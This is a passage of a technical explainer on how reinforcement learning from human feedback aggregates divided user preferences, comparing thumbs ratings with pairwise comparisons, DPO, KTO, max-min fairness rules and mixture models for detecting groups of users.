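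Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on comparisons made by its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it. Thumbs ratings could prevent this if well-off students still approve of answers that include the grant. If they give those answers a thumbs-down for being irrelevant, the assistant would learn to mention the grant less from thumbs ratings too.

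B is arguably the better choice in the 60/40 case, but the approval rate can also give a few people too much power. Suppose 95% of users love A and merely tolerate B, while 5% approve only B. B still wins by 100% to 95%, even though A is a much better answer for almost everyone. Neither thumbs ratings nor comparisons record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't in general reveal even the ranking of responses by average utility. Regression on numerical utility ratings would converge on that average, but a thumbs rating records only whether a person found the response good enough.

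Users who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the 60/40 case, the majority could dishonestly give B a thumbs-down, which would cut B's approval rate to 40% and make A the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out a similar incentive to misreport comparisons. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a payment scheme under which raters do best by answering honestly, but it applies to raters who state a probability for each answer rather than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

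### The influence of the alternatives

A response's average win rate depends on which alternatives it is compared with, so a small change in those alternatives can change which response DPO ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. DPO ranks the second response first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks the first response first when the third makes up 4%. More data doesn't help, because the average win rate itself has changed.

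To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how strongly groups of different political leanings favored each answer, and calculated the win rates. Changing how often each answer appears as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. The disagreements are between real respondents, but they chose from lists rather than comparing pairs, so the win rates come from a model of their choices.

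Thumbs ratings don't have this problem as long as people judge each response on its own. B's approval rate stays the same however often the system shows A, provided the same mix of people rates B.

Both kinds of feedback can favor a response that no one strongly prefers. In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, equal numbers of users want long summaries, want short ones, or slightly prefer medium ones. Users who want long summaries score them 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Users who want short summaries swap the scores for long and short. The remaining users score medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries have the highest average win rate by a very small margin.

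With thumbs ratings, the result depends on how lenient the raters are. If a score of 0 means even odds of a thumbs-up, medium summaries get an approval rate of 0.73 and the others 0.66. If the raters are stricter and every score drops by 2, medium summaries get 0.27 and the others 0.37. The medium summaries are a compromise that nobody objects to, which is enough to put them ahead with lenient raters but not with strict ones, who approve mainly of summaries they love.

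Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied pooling on real comparisons, using a dataset in which people judged half the pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the model trained on both halves was 68.2% accurate, the helpfulness model was 72.6% accurate, and the harmlessness model was 49.5% accurate, no better than guessing.

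They then trained a single model to predict a range of scores for each response, without giving it the criterion the raters had used. When they ranked responses by the low end of the range, one version preferred the harmful answer on only 13.4% of the jailbreaks and had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. A single model trained on comparisons can therefore detect some disagreement without separate vectors. The method doesn't apply directly to thumbs ratings, because a 60% approval rate is as ambiguous as the 51/49 split in the earlier example.

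### What KTO does with a divided vote

KTO, the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues built for yes-or-no labels, doesn't fit the approval rate. It trains the language model directly, starting from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write a response than the reference model is, and let z₀ be an estimate of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference overall. Write u = β(r − z₀), where β controls how quickly the effect of a change levels off. The loss is

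- λ_D(1 − σ(u)) for a response labelled desirable, and
- λ_U σ(u) for one labelled undesirable.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. For a response with approval rate p, the average loss is then p + (1 − 2p)σ(u). This falls as u rises if p is above 0.5 and grows if p is below 0.5, so training pushes a response up when most of its ratings approve and down when most disapprove. In the three-response example, KTO pushes A and C up and B down, although 48% of ratings approve B. It also pushes up a response with 99% approval, but only about six times as strongly as A.

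The dividing line moves when the weights change. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. If 90% of ratings are thumbs-ups and both kinds have equal total weight, the line is at an approval rate of 0.9. With a ratio of 1.5, it is at about 0.86. In either case, a reply that 80% of users like would lose probability. That is reasonable if most replies do better, but KTO follows a simple majority only when every rating has the same weight.

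Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about contradictory feedback that might seem to settle how KTO and DPO handle disagreement. It concerns one prompt with two possible responses, a and b. A share p of comparisons, more than half, prefers a, and the rest prefer b. DPO's best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). In DPO, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO therefore ends up more likely to write b, the minority's choice, if

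$$\frac{\text{reference probability of } b}{\text{reference probability of } a} > \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For p = 0.6 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the reference model only has to give b a probability above 60%. At β = 0.1, which Ethayarajh and colleagues use for both methods unless they state otherwise, the right-hand side is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the reference model has to give b a probability above about 98.3%.

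Odds of 58 to 1 are less extreme than they sound for whole replies. A language model computes the probability of a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If two replies have 200 fragments each, a 2% difference in the typical probability per fragment is enough to produce those odds. DPO could therefore easily leave the minority's response more likely because the reference model already favored it, even though DPO had moved the odds toward the majority.

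Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, each KTO update raises the likelihood of the majority's response relative to the minority's. They present this as better worst-case behavior on noisy and inconsistent feedback. It is better if the minority's ratings are mistakes, but if the minority has different tastes, KTO overrides them more consistently than DPO does. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and add that it could make users' tastes more alike if those tastes adapt to the models they use.

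The theorem also assumes that each comparison is split into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser, so the approval rates for a and b, 60% and 40%, add up to 100%. Real thumbs ratings needn't do so. In the 60/40 case above, where everyone approves B, KTO with equal weights promotes both responses but promotes B more strongly, even though B loses the comparisons.

### The impossibility result and the max-min rule

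Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward. The argument starts from the averaging of choice probabilities. With two groups, the pooled probability differs from group 1's own by the share of group 2 times the difference between the groups. A group therefore fares worse the smaller it is and the more unusual its preferences are. For linear rewards on comparisons, Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a minimum distance between the pooled vector φ* and the vector φᵤ* of group u:

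$$\|\varphi^*-\varphi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here ηᵤ is group u's share, D is an upper limit on the length of the embeddings, and ε measures how much more group u differs from a reference group in its choices than any other group does. The paper then shows that a language model trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the best model for group u, by an amount that also grows with ε and shrinks with ηᵤ.

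If two groups want opposite answers, a model that gives everyone the same answer will serve at least one group worse than a model made for that group alone, even with perfect information about both groups' rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that learning several rewards doesn't settle what a single language model should do.

Their experiments show which users are served worse when preferences are pooled. They had GPT-4 play users from two groups with different tastes, trained one reward model on the pooled comparisons, and measured its held-out accuracy.

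| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At ratios of 2:1 and above, the model is less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. An engineer who looked only at the average over all users might not notice, because accuracy weighted by group size is about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1. The top row also suggests that the groups had some tastes in common, since any single model would average 0.5 if their tastes were completely opposite.

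Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a reward for each group and then maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. This max-min rule comes from egalitarian theories of social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on the pooled comparisons produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. This was a fairly easy case because the majority didn't care about length, so a short, positive review suited everyone.

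A larger test used three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 judge whether each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. After training on comparisons pooled at a ratio of 10:1, the new answers won only 45% to 46% of the time when judged by the minorities' preferences. With max-min they won 56% to 60% of the time, and win rates for the majorities rose slightly too. Part of this gain probably comes from balanced data, since Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have learned the max-min rewards from evenly split users. When the pooled data was also split evenly, max-min's advantage for the same groups was 2 to 8 percentage points, some of which could be chance because there were only 50 test prompts.

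Shirali and colleagues have a more basic objection to using max-min with comparisons. Comparisons don't fix a zero point, so adding 10 to every score in one group can change which group looks worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, the only way to combine the groups' rewards so that the ranking never depends on such arbitrary choices is a weighted sum, with or without an added constant. They recommend the plain average over users.

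Thumbs ratings partly answer this objection, because an approval probability has a fixed meaning. A max-min rule could maximize the approval rate in the group where it is lowest. But a group that rarely presses thumbs-up for anything would then look badly served and might control the outcome, however small the group is.

### When everyone must get the same response

Sometimes a developer can serve only one response, because the system may not know who is asking or because, as Shirali and colleagues point out, a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. The developer then needs a rule for combining preferences. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine-learning systems already contain such rules in their loss functions, often ones that nobody deliberately chose. The table applies four rules to the example with a 60%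 group and a 40% group.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | C |
| Average win rate against the other two | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.51 | A |
| Average score (log-odds of approval) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.41 | A |
| Approval rate in the worse-off group | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | C |

If C weren't available, A would win on overall approval and B would win under the max-min rule. Choosing B would lower overall approval from 58% to 48% but raise the lower of the two groups' approval rates from 10% to 20%. A developer could also serve A and B at random. Serving A 47% of the time would give both groups an approval rate of about 53%, which is better under max-min than always serving the same answer.

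Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on whose dissatisfaction should count most, which Shirali and colleagues regard as a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one. To use the average score or the max-min rule, a developer has to know the groups, or at least how individual users rate. Whether thumbs ratings can reveal that is a separate problem. A developer can compute the approval rate from the pooled ratings alone. Even a developer who knew each group's tastes exactly would still serve C to maximize the approval rate with a single response.

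## What thumbs ratings can reveal about groups of users

A system can serve each group its favorite response only if it can detect the groups from the ratings. That depends mainly on whether the log records which ratings came from the same user.

### One rating per user

In the running example, group 1 (60% of the ratings) approves response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.2, while group 2 approves them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If each user rates one response and never returns, the developer sees only the pooled approval rates, 58% for A and 48% for B. A uniform population, in which every person approves A and B with those probabilities, would produce the same log. Only the divided population would benefit from personalization, but the developer can't tell the two apart from these ratings, even with more users.

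A developer who assumes that scores are linear in the features could infer two groups of users from one rating per user, but the inference depends on that assumption. Suppose two lenient groups of equal size have opposite preference vectors. Their pooled ratings favor bland responses over divisive ones, whichever group the divisive ones please. No single linear vector can produce this pattern, but a uniform population that likes bland responses, with scores that are not linear in the features, would fit the data just as well.

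### What a second rating adds

If every user rates both A and B, a user in group 1 approves both with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a user in group 2 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The share of all users who approve both is therefore 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.144. In the uniform population, the two ratings are independent, so the share is 0.58 × 0.48 = 0.278.

| One user's ratings | Two groups | Uniform population |
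|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0.144 | 0.278 |
| Only A up | 0.436 | 0.302 |
| Only B up | 0.336 | 0.202 |
| Both down | 0.084 | 0.218 |

The difference between 0.144 and 0.278 is the covariance of the two ratings. With two groups it equals

$$\operatorname{cov}(A,B)=\pi_1\pi_2\,(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)$$

where the π's are the groups' shares and a and b are their approval probabilities for A and B. Here that is 0.24 × 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.134. An effect this large would stand out by three standard errors with only about 30 users who rated both responses. If the groups differed by just 0.2 on each response, it would take about 6,000.

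Ratings of the compromise response C don't help reveal the groups. Both groups approve it with probability 0.6, so its ratings have zero covariance with those of any other response. A chatbot that has learned to give inoffensive compromises therefore collects ratings that reveal little about its users.

A second rating from the same user is useful in practice. The chance that a user approves B drops from 0.48 to 0.25 after a thumbs-up on A, and rises to 0.80 after a thumbs-down on A. A system can use these figures without knowing which groups of users produce them.

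### Why two rated responses don't fix the groups

A mixture model assumes that each user belongs to one of several unseen groups. In this example it has five unknowns, which are one group's share of users and four approval probabilities. The ratings supply only three quantities, the two approval rates and the share of users who approve both, so many different pairs of groups fit. For example, two equal groups would produce exactly the same table if one approved A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.06, and the other approved A with probability 0.26 and B with probability 0.90.

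The difference matters for fairness when the developer must choose either A or B for everyone. Under the max-min rule, the developer would choose B with the original groups but A with the alternative groups, where the lower of the two approval probabilities is 0.26 for A and 0.06 for B. Data on A and B alone cannot settle which choice is right.

A third response can. Suppose the groups approve response D with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. There are now seven unknowns, one share and six approval probabilities, and seven observable quantities: three approval rates, three pairwise shares and the share of users who approve all three. To solve for the groups' sizes, subtract each response's approval rate from each user's rating (1 for up, 0 for down), multiply the three results for each user, and average over users. Calling this average T,

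$$\frac{T^2}{\operatorname{cov}(A,B)\,\operatorname{cov}(A,D)\,\operatorname{cov}(B,D)}=\frac{(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2}{\pi_1\pi_2}$$

In the example, the left side of the equation is 1/6. Since the two groups' shares add up to 1, their product is 0.24, so the shares are 60% and 40%. The covariances then give the gap between the groups' approval rates on each response, and combining these gaps with the overall approval rates gives each group's rate. If we used C instead of D, two of the covariances would be zero and the method would fail.

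Three-way patterns are harder to measure than two-way ones. T is only 0.013 here, and distinguishing it from zero with the same confidence takes roughly 700 users instead of 30.

### The general result for K groups

Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, treat the problem for any number of groups K and any set of yes-or-no observations. Unlimited data determine the groups uniquely, apart from the order in which one lists them, under these conditions:

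- Within a group, a person's ratings are independent of one another.
- At least 2K − 1 of the rated items separate every pair of groups, meaning that no two groups approve any of these items with the same probability.
- Every group has a share above zero.

Two groups therefore need three items, three groups need five, and ten groups need nineteen. Having at least as many observable quantities as unknowns is not always enough for the guarantee. Three groups and four items give 14 unknowns and 15 observable quantities, but the guarantee requires a fifth item.

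The requirement of 2K − 1 items covers the worst case. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) contrasts it with "generic" identification, for which the number of items need only grow with the logarithm of K. Generic identification allows exceptions, but Allman, Matias and Rhodes explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) that these have measure zero, so groups with randomly drawn approval probabilities would almost never be among them. K must still be limited, because n items allow only 2ⁿ patterns of ratings, and 2ⁿ groups, each with its own fixed pattern, can reproduce any data.

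Even when the groups are identifiable, finding them can take a very large number of users. The number that Gordon and colleagues' algorithm needs grows like 1/ζ raised to a multiple of K, where K is the number of groups and ζ is the smallest gap between any two groups' approval probabilities on any item. They prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no algorithm could do much better. Adding groups also lowers the largest possible ζ. With five groups, ζ can be at most 0.25, because all five approval probabilities for an item must lie between 0 and 1.

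A developer may not need to identify the true groups. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2020) distinguishes that task from learning a model that reproduces the data. The two pairs of groups above reproduce the data on A and B equally well and make the same prediction about B for a user who has rated A, so either pair is enough to predict that rating. The result of a rule such as max-min, however, depends on who the groups are.

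The main obstacle for chatbots is the assumption that many users rate the same items, which holds for films and web pages. A chatbot writes a new reply to each prompt, so most replies have at most one rater, and nobody can calculate how often users approve both replies in a given pair. The developer has to group similar replies or describe them by shared features. Any conclusion about groups of users then depends on whether those features capture what people were reacting to.

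### Finding similar users from likes alone

Recommender systems often look for users with similar ratings instead of estimating groups. Heckel and Ramchandran (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Online One-Class Collaborative Filtering*, prove how well this can work when users report some of their likes and none of their dislikes. In their model, each user belongs to one of K types, and users of the same type find the same items likable. A user who likes a recommended item says so with probability p, so a user who doesn't respond may have either disliked the item or liked it without saying so.

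Their algorithm sometimes recommends the same items to everyone to find out which users are similar, and sometimes recommends random items to find out what each type likes. The rest of the time, it recommends whatever a user's nearest neighbors have liked. They prove that after a cold start of roughly (log N)/p² recommendations per user, where N is the number of users, nearly all recommendations are likable, apart from a fraction spent exploring new items. The result requires that the types are distinct enough, that each type has enough users, and that each user likes at least some minimum share of the items.

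The p² arises because two users show that they are alike only when both respond to the same item. If people report one like in ten, the cold start lasts about a hundred times as long as if they reported every like. The dependence on p is close to unavoidable. For example, with 20 types and p = 0.1, in some populations no algorithm can make more than 55% of its first 50 recommendations likable.

Adding thumbs-down ratings would reduce the number of ratings needed for the cold start by less than the factor of 1/p that Heckel and Ramchandran conclude. Their case with dislikes assumes p = 1, where users report every like, so silence means dislike. But having a thumbs-down button doesn't make people respond every time. If users press either button after only one reply in ten, two users still both rate the same item only once in a hundred times.

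They checked the scaling on 1,000 MovieLens users' ratings of 500 films, counting 4 or 5 stars as a like. Rescaling time by p² made the learning curves for p = 1, 0.75 and 0.5 coincide. But they simulated missing responses at random, with the same p for everyone. The system could also choose what to show, whereas a chatbot's users choose their own prompts and rate only a small share of the replies.

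### What comparisons and rankings reveal

Most recent work on hidden groups uses pairwise comparisons or rankings. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one comparison per user is not enough to reveal the groups, even with linear scores. The example is again two equal groups with opposite vectors, β and −β, so every comparison splits 50/50, as it would if everyone chose at random.

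Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose among three responses instead of two. Suppose the people with β score three responses 2, 0 and −2, so the people with −β score them −2, 0 and 2. The middle response gets only 12% of the choices, because both groups prefer an extreme, whereas it would get a third if everyone chose at random. They use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of linear preference vectors, even with one choice per person. The features must vary enough, and what people see must be independent of their tastes, which isn't the case when users write their own prompts.

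A test with simulated users covered three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each user chose one phrase that suited them. Going from two options to three raised held-out accuracy for the opposite types from 0.515 and 0.550 to 0.584 for both, still far below the 0.76 and 0.77 reached by models trained with the types known. For the remaining type, the third option slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.651 to 0.634.

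The paper's subtitle, which refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", goes further than its proof. The coin-toss example shows only that single comparisons by anonymous users are insufficient. If the same person answers several comparisons, someone with β consistently favors one kind of response, and this can be detected from the covariances, as it can for thumbs ratings. Gordon and colleagues' theorem covers comparisons too, since a comparison is also a yes-or-no observation. Chidambaram and colleagues note that many varied comparisons can identify one person's vector without data from other users, but the number must grow with the number of features. For an embedding of 4,096 entries, that means at least 4,096 comparisons from one person.

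Short rankings have a similar limit. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one that ranks four responses A, B, C, D and one that ranks them B, A, D, C. Rankings of three or fewer responses can't distinguish these groups from two equal groups that rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. They show that half the people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same people. Building on an earlier theorem, Li and colleagues state that rankings of m responses can't always identify K groups if m is 2K − 1 or less. In their synthetic tests with three and four groups, using pairwise comparisons to assign rankings to groups worked no better than random guessing.

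Their remedy is to generate extra responses and place them at the bottom of each ranking. On average, this and the rest of their method improved clustering accuracy by 43.7% over simpler models. However, no rater judged the extra responses, so their placement is an assumption, although over 81% of those that Li and colleagues scored with trained ranking models fell below the existing responses. Their model also assigns each ranking to a group separately. If the data recorded who made each ranking, two short ones from the same person, A against B and C against D, would provide the missing information.

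A split vote may have causes other than different tastes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three explanations for a 50/50 split in a forced choice: the population is firmly divided, each person's answer varies from moment to moment, or people find the responses equally good and pick one because they have to. One anonymous choice per person isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. If two random raters disagree half the time but a single rater changes their answer only one time in ten, most of the disagreement is lasting. None of it is lasting if raters change their own answers as often as they disagree with each other. Letting people abstain shows how many have no clear preference.

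Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theorems. The method also assumes that a person's second answer depends on their taste and not on their memory of the first. If someone repeats their first answer from memory, a whim will look like a settled taste.

The same calculation works for thumbs ratings. In the running example, 49% of users would approve A both times if asked on two separate occasions, compared with 34% in the uniform population. Thumbs ratings also let users approve two nearly equal responses instead of choosing between them. The borderline case is instead a response that everyone finds barely acceptable, where the approval rate is near 50% even though users don't disagree about taste.

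### An absolute level that differs from person to person

Unlike thumbs ratings, comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model's scores. In a personal reward model, the zero point can differ for each combination of prompt and user. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the preferred response to the second prompt scores far below the rejected response to the first, so no single threshold can separate what the user likes from what they dislike.

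Xu and colleagues need such a threshold because they want to label single responses that no user has judged. They train the model to keep the average score of each pair near zero, which turns both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5. They then fit a threshold for each user and train on the responses that score clearly above or below it. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 labelled comparisons per new user, this predicted 81.0% of new users' held-out choices, against 78.1% for one pooled reward model. Centering the pairs is a useful convention, but it can't recover whether a user found both replies good or both bad, because comparisons don't record that. If both replies to a prompt were terrible, one of them still ends up above zero, whereas thumbs ratings could have marked both as bad.

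The drawback of thumbs ratings is that they also depend on how lenient each user is. Suppose everyone has the same taste, but half the users approve any response with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A randomly chosen user then approves both of two given responses with probability 0.45, compared with 0.36 if the ratings were independent. A mixture model will correctly find two groups, but the groups don't disagree about which responses are better, so giving each its own preference vector would gain nothing. When users compare two responses instead, leniency raises both scores equally and cancels out.

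The sign of the covariance helps distinguish leniency from taste. A more lenient person is more likely to approve every response, so leniency alone can only make covariances positive. The −0.134 between A and B therefore has to come from a difference in taste. A positive covariance might mean that the two responses appeal to the same people, or that lenient people approve of both. Leniency can also hide a conflict of taste by pulling a negative covariance toward zero.

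The usual way to separate the two is to give every user u a personal intercept:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up})=\sigma\big(w_u\cdot\varphi(x,y)+b+a_u\big)$$

The number aᵤ measures how much more lenient than average this user is, and the vector wᵤ describes their taste. One rating per user is not enough to tell the two apart. Even if we already knew a user's taste, estimating their leniency with a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds would take about 16 ratings if they approve half of what they see and about 44 if they approve 90%. If a user has only ever pressed thumbs-up, their leniency has no finite best estimate.

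Statisticians use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each person toward the average, and pulls harder when the person has given few ratings. *PEBS* (2026) recommends it for reward models, arguing that combining ratings without adjusting for how each person uses the scale confuses rating habits with response quality.

Another approach removes leniency without estimating it. If a user gave one of two replies a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, the probability that the first got the thumbs-up is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores without the intercept. This turns the two ratings into a pairwise comparison. But it uses only pairs with opposite ratings, which are 18% of pairs for a user who approves 90% of replies, and it again loses the absolute level. The two replies also usually answer different prompts, so one may get the thumbs-up because its prompt was easier rather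 than because the reply was better.

All these corrections depend on knowing who gave each rating. *BA-DPO* (2026), which fits a bias coefficient for each rater in comparison data, points out that related methods lack one because their datasets don't record raters' identities. A coefficient for how much a rater likes long answers is also mathematically the same as one weight in a preference vector, so the data can't show whether it is a bias to correct or a preference to satisfy. A fixed intercept may also be too simple. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's judgements shift with their state during a session, in which case fatigue could be mistaken for a change in taste.

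### Who chooses to rate

Some users rate a reply only when it annoys them, and others only when it delights them. Even if the two groups have identical tastes, their ratings make it look as if one dislikes everything and the other likes everything.

A personal intercept can correct for part of this. Suppose a user approves of a response with probability p, and presses the button with probability g when satisfied and h when dissatisfied. Among the ratings they actually leave, the odds of a thumbs-up are

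$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{g}{h}$$

The habit adds a constant, log(g/h), to the log-odds, and the intercept absorbs it along with leniency. The model can still learn the user's taste, but it can't distinguish a user who is hard to please from one who is quick to complain. Users who only complain contribute nothing, because their ratings never vary.

An intercept for each user can't correct for rating habits that vary by subject. A programmer might report every faulty piece of code but ignore mediocre poems. Their ratings would then suggest a strong dislike of the chatbot's code and no opinion of its poetry, though they may think the code is better. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The developer would have to ask for ratings on a random sample of replies and get most people to answer.

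### How much disagreement the shared features need

A system with few ratings per person can learn one set of features from everyone's feedback and fit only a short vector for each user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* studies data in which people choose the best of several responses, and finds that feedback from many users is enough to learn those features only if the users are different enough.

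Suppose every user weighs technical depth and jokes in the ratio 2 to −1. Their ratings then reveal only the combination 2 × depth − jokes, so the system can't learn depth and jokes as separate features. It would poorly serve a newcomer who wants both, no matter how many earlier users had given feedback. If some of those earlier users had liked jokes, the system could have learned the two features separately.

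The paper requires the users' vectors to span only the directions in which a change to the features could alter somebody's best response. It proves that when this condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic growth is slow, so a system that doesn't meet the condition might still work tolerably well for a long time.

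The proof assumes that the system knows who is choosing and that each user's best response beats the alternatives by a fixed margin, which excludes the nearly equal responses that Saravanan and colleagues worry about. It doesn't cover thumbs ratings, where the system would also have to learn each user's leniency. But the users' vectors limit how many directions of taste any form of feedback can reveal. If a population consists of two groups with one vector each, its ratings can reveal at most two directions, even if each group has a million members.

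## How several vectors are learned and updated from new ratings

If a log records who gave each rating, a system can estimate several preference vectors from it. The methods differ mainly in what they store about each person. Some store the probability that the person belongs to each of a few groups, some store a short list of weights on features that all users share, and some store a code that a neural network computes from the person's ratings. All of them learn most of the model from the whole population, so a new user's few ratings only have to determine the small part specific to that user.

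### Estimating groups and memberships together

Estimating a mixture model with K groups is circular, because fitting each group's preference vector requires the memberships, and working out the memberships requires the vectors. The standard solution, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between the two. For thumbs ratings it takes these steps:

1. Guess the groups' shares πₖ and give each group a different starting vector wₖ.
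2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given that user's ratings so far.
3. Set each group's share to its average membership probability. Then refit each wₖ by logistic regression on everyone's ratings, counting a rating in proportion to its author's membership in group k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Let tₘ be 1 if the user's m-th rating is a thumbs-up and 0 if it is a thumbs-down, and let pₖₘ = σ(wₖ·φₘ + b) be the approval probability that group k's vector predicts for that response. The membership probability in step 2 is

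$$\gamma_{uk}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_m p_{km}^{\,t_m}(1-p_{km})^{1-t_m}}{\sum_j \pi_j\prod_m p_{jm}^{\,t_m}(1-p_{jm})^{1-t_m}}$$

In the running example, group 1 (60% of users) approves A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and group 2 with 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the developer doesn't know this and starts with two equal groups, one approving A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. A user who approves only A then has a 69% chance of belonging to the first group, a user who approves only B has a 31% chance, and users who approve both or neither stay at 50%. Refitting with these membership probabilities changes the first group's approval probabilities to 0.72 and 0.34, and the second group's to 0.43 and 0.63. After one round, the groups differ by about 0.3 on each response instead of 0.2, and further rounds increase the difference until the groups fit the data. Two responses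 aren't enough to determine the groups, so the result here depends on the starting guess.

No round of EM makes the recorded ratings less probable, but EM can stop at a poor solution. If all the groups start with the same vector, every user's membership equals the groups' shares, so every refit gives all the groups the same vector and the result is the ordinary pooled model. Developers therefore usually run EM from several random starting points.

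### What a new rating changes

Once a developer has fitted the groups, updating a user's membership takes one multiplication per rating. A newcomer has a 0.60 chance of belonging to group 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Users in group 1 are nine times as likely to approve A as users in group 2, so if the newcomer approves A, the odds rise to 13.5 and the probability to 0.93. Users in group 1 are also eight times as likely to reject B, so if the newcomer then rejects B, the odds rise to 108 and the probability to 0.99.

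Two ratings are enough here only because the groups are so different. If, for each response, one group approved with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, a typical member of group 1 would need about 50 ratings to reach 0.99.

The update can also assign a high probability to something false. A lenient user might approve everything. Each approval of a reply like A multiplies the odds of group 1 by 9, and each approval of a reply like B multiplies them by 2/9, so each pair doubles them. After ten pairs, the model assigns a 99.9% probability to this user belonging to group 1, even though group 1 rejects most replies like B. This happens because the formula compares only the groups in the model, and although none of them fits these ratings well, group 1 fits slightly better than the rest.

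Old ratings cause a similar problem when tastes change. Suppose a user's first hundred ratings are fifty approvals of replies like A and fifty rejections of replies like B. If the user then switches completely to group 2's tastes, the estimated membership takes about 116 more ratings to shift to group 2. MM, by contrast, can delete a vector after a few thumbs-downs. A mixture model can respond faster if the developer gives old ratings less weight, but its membership estimates then become less certain for users whose tastes haven't changed.

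### Assigning each user to one group

A simpler version of the mixture model assigns every user entirely to the group that explains their judgements best. Park and colleagues choose the vectors to maximize

$$\sum_u\;\max_k\;\sum_m \log P_{w_k}(\text{judgement } m \text{ of user } u)$$

Hard assignment would count the user who has approved A once fully toward group 1's vector, whereas EM would count that user 93% toward group 1 and 7% toward group 2. Hard assignment takes less compute, since each rating trains one vector, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about which group users with few ratings belong to.

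Park and colleagues first learn shared features from everyone's comparisons and then find the groups. They prove an upper limit on how much reward this procedure can lose. Adding groups raises one part of the limit, because there are more vectors to estimate from the same data, and lowers another, because members of smaller groups have more similar tastes. Halving the limit takes about sixteen times as many judgements per user, compared with four times as many for personal vectors built on shared features. This slow improvement may reflect the difficulty of the proof, which has to cover every possible way of assigning users to groups, more than the method's actual performance.

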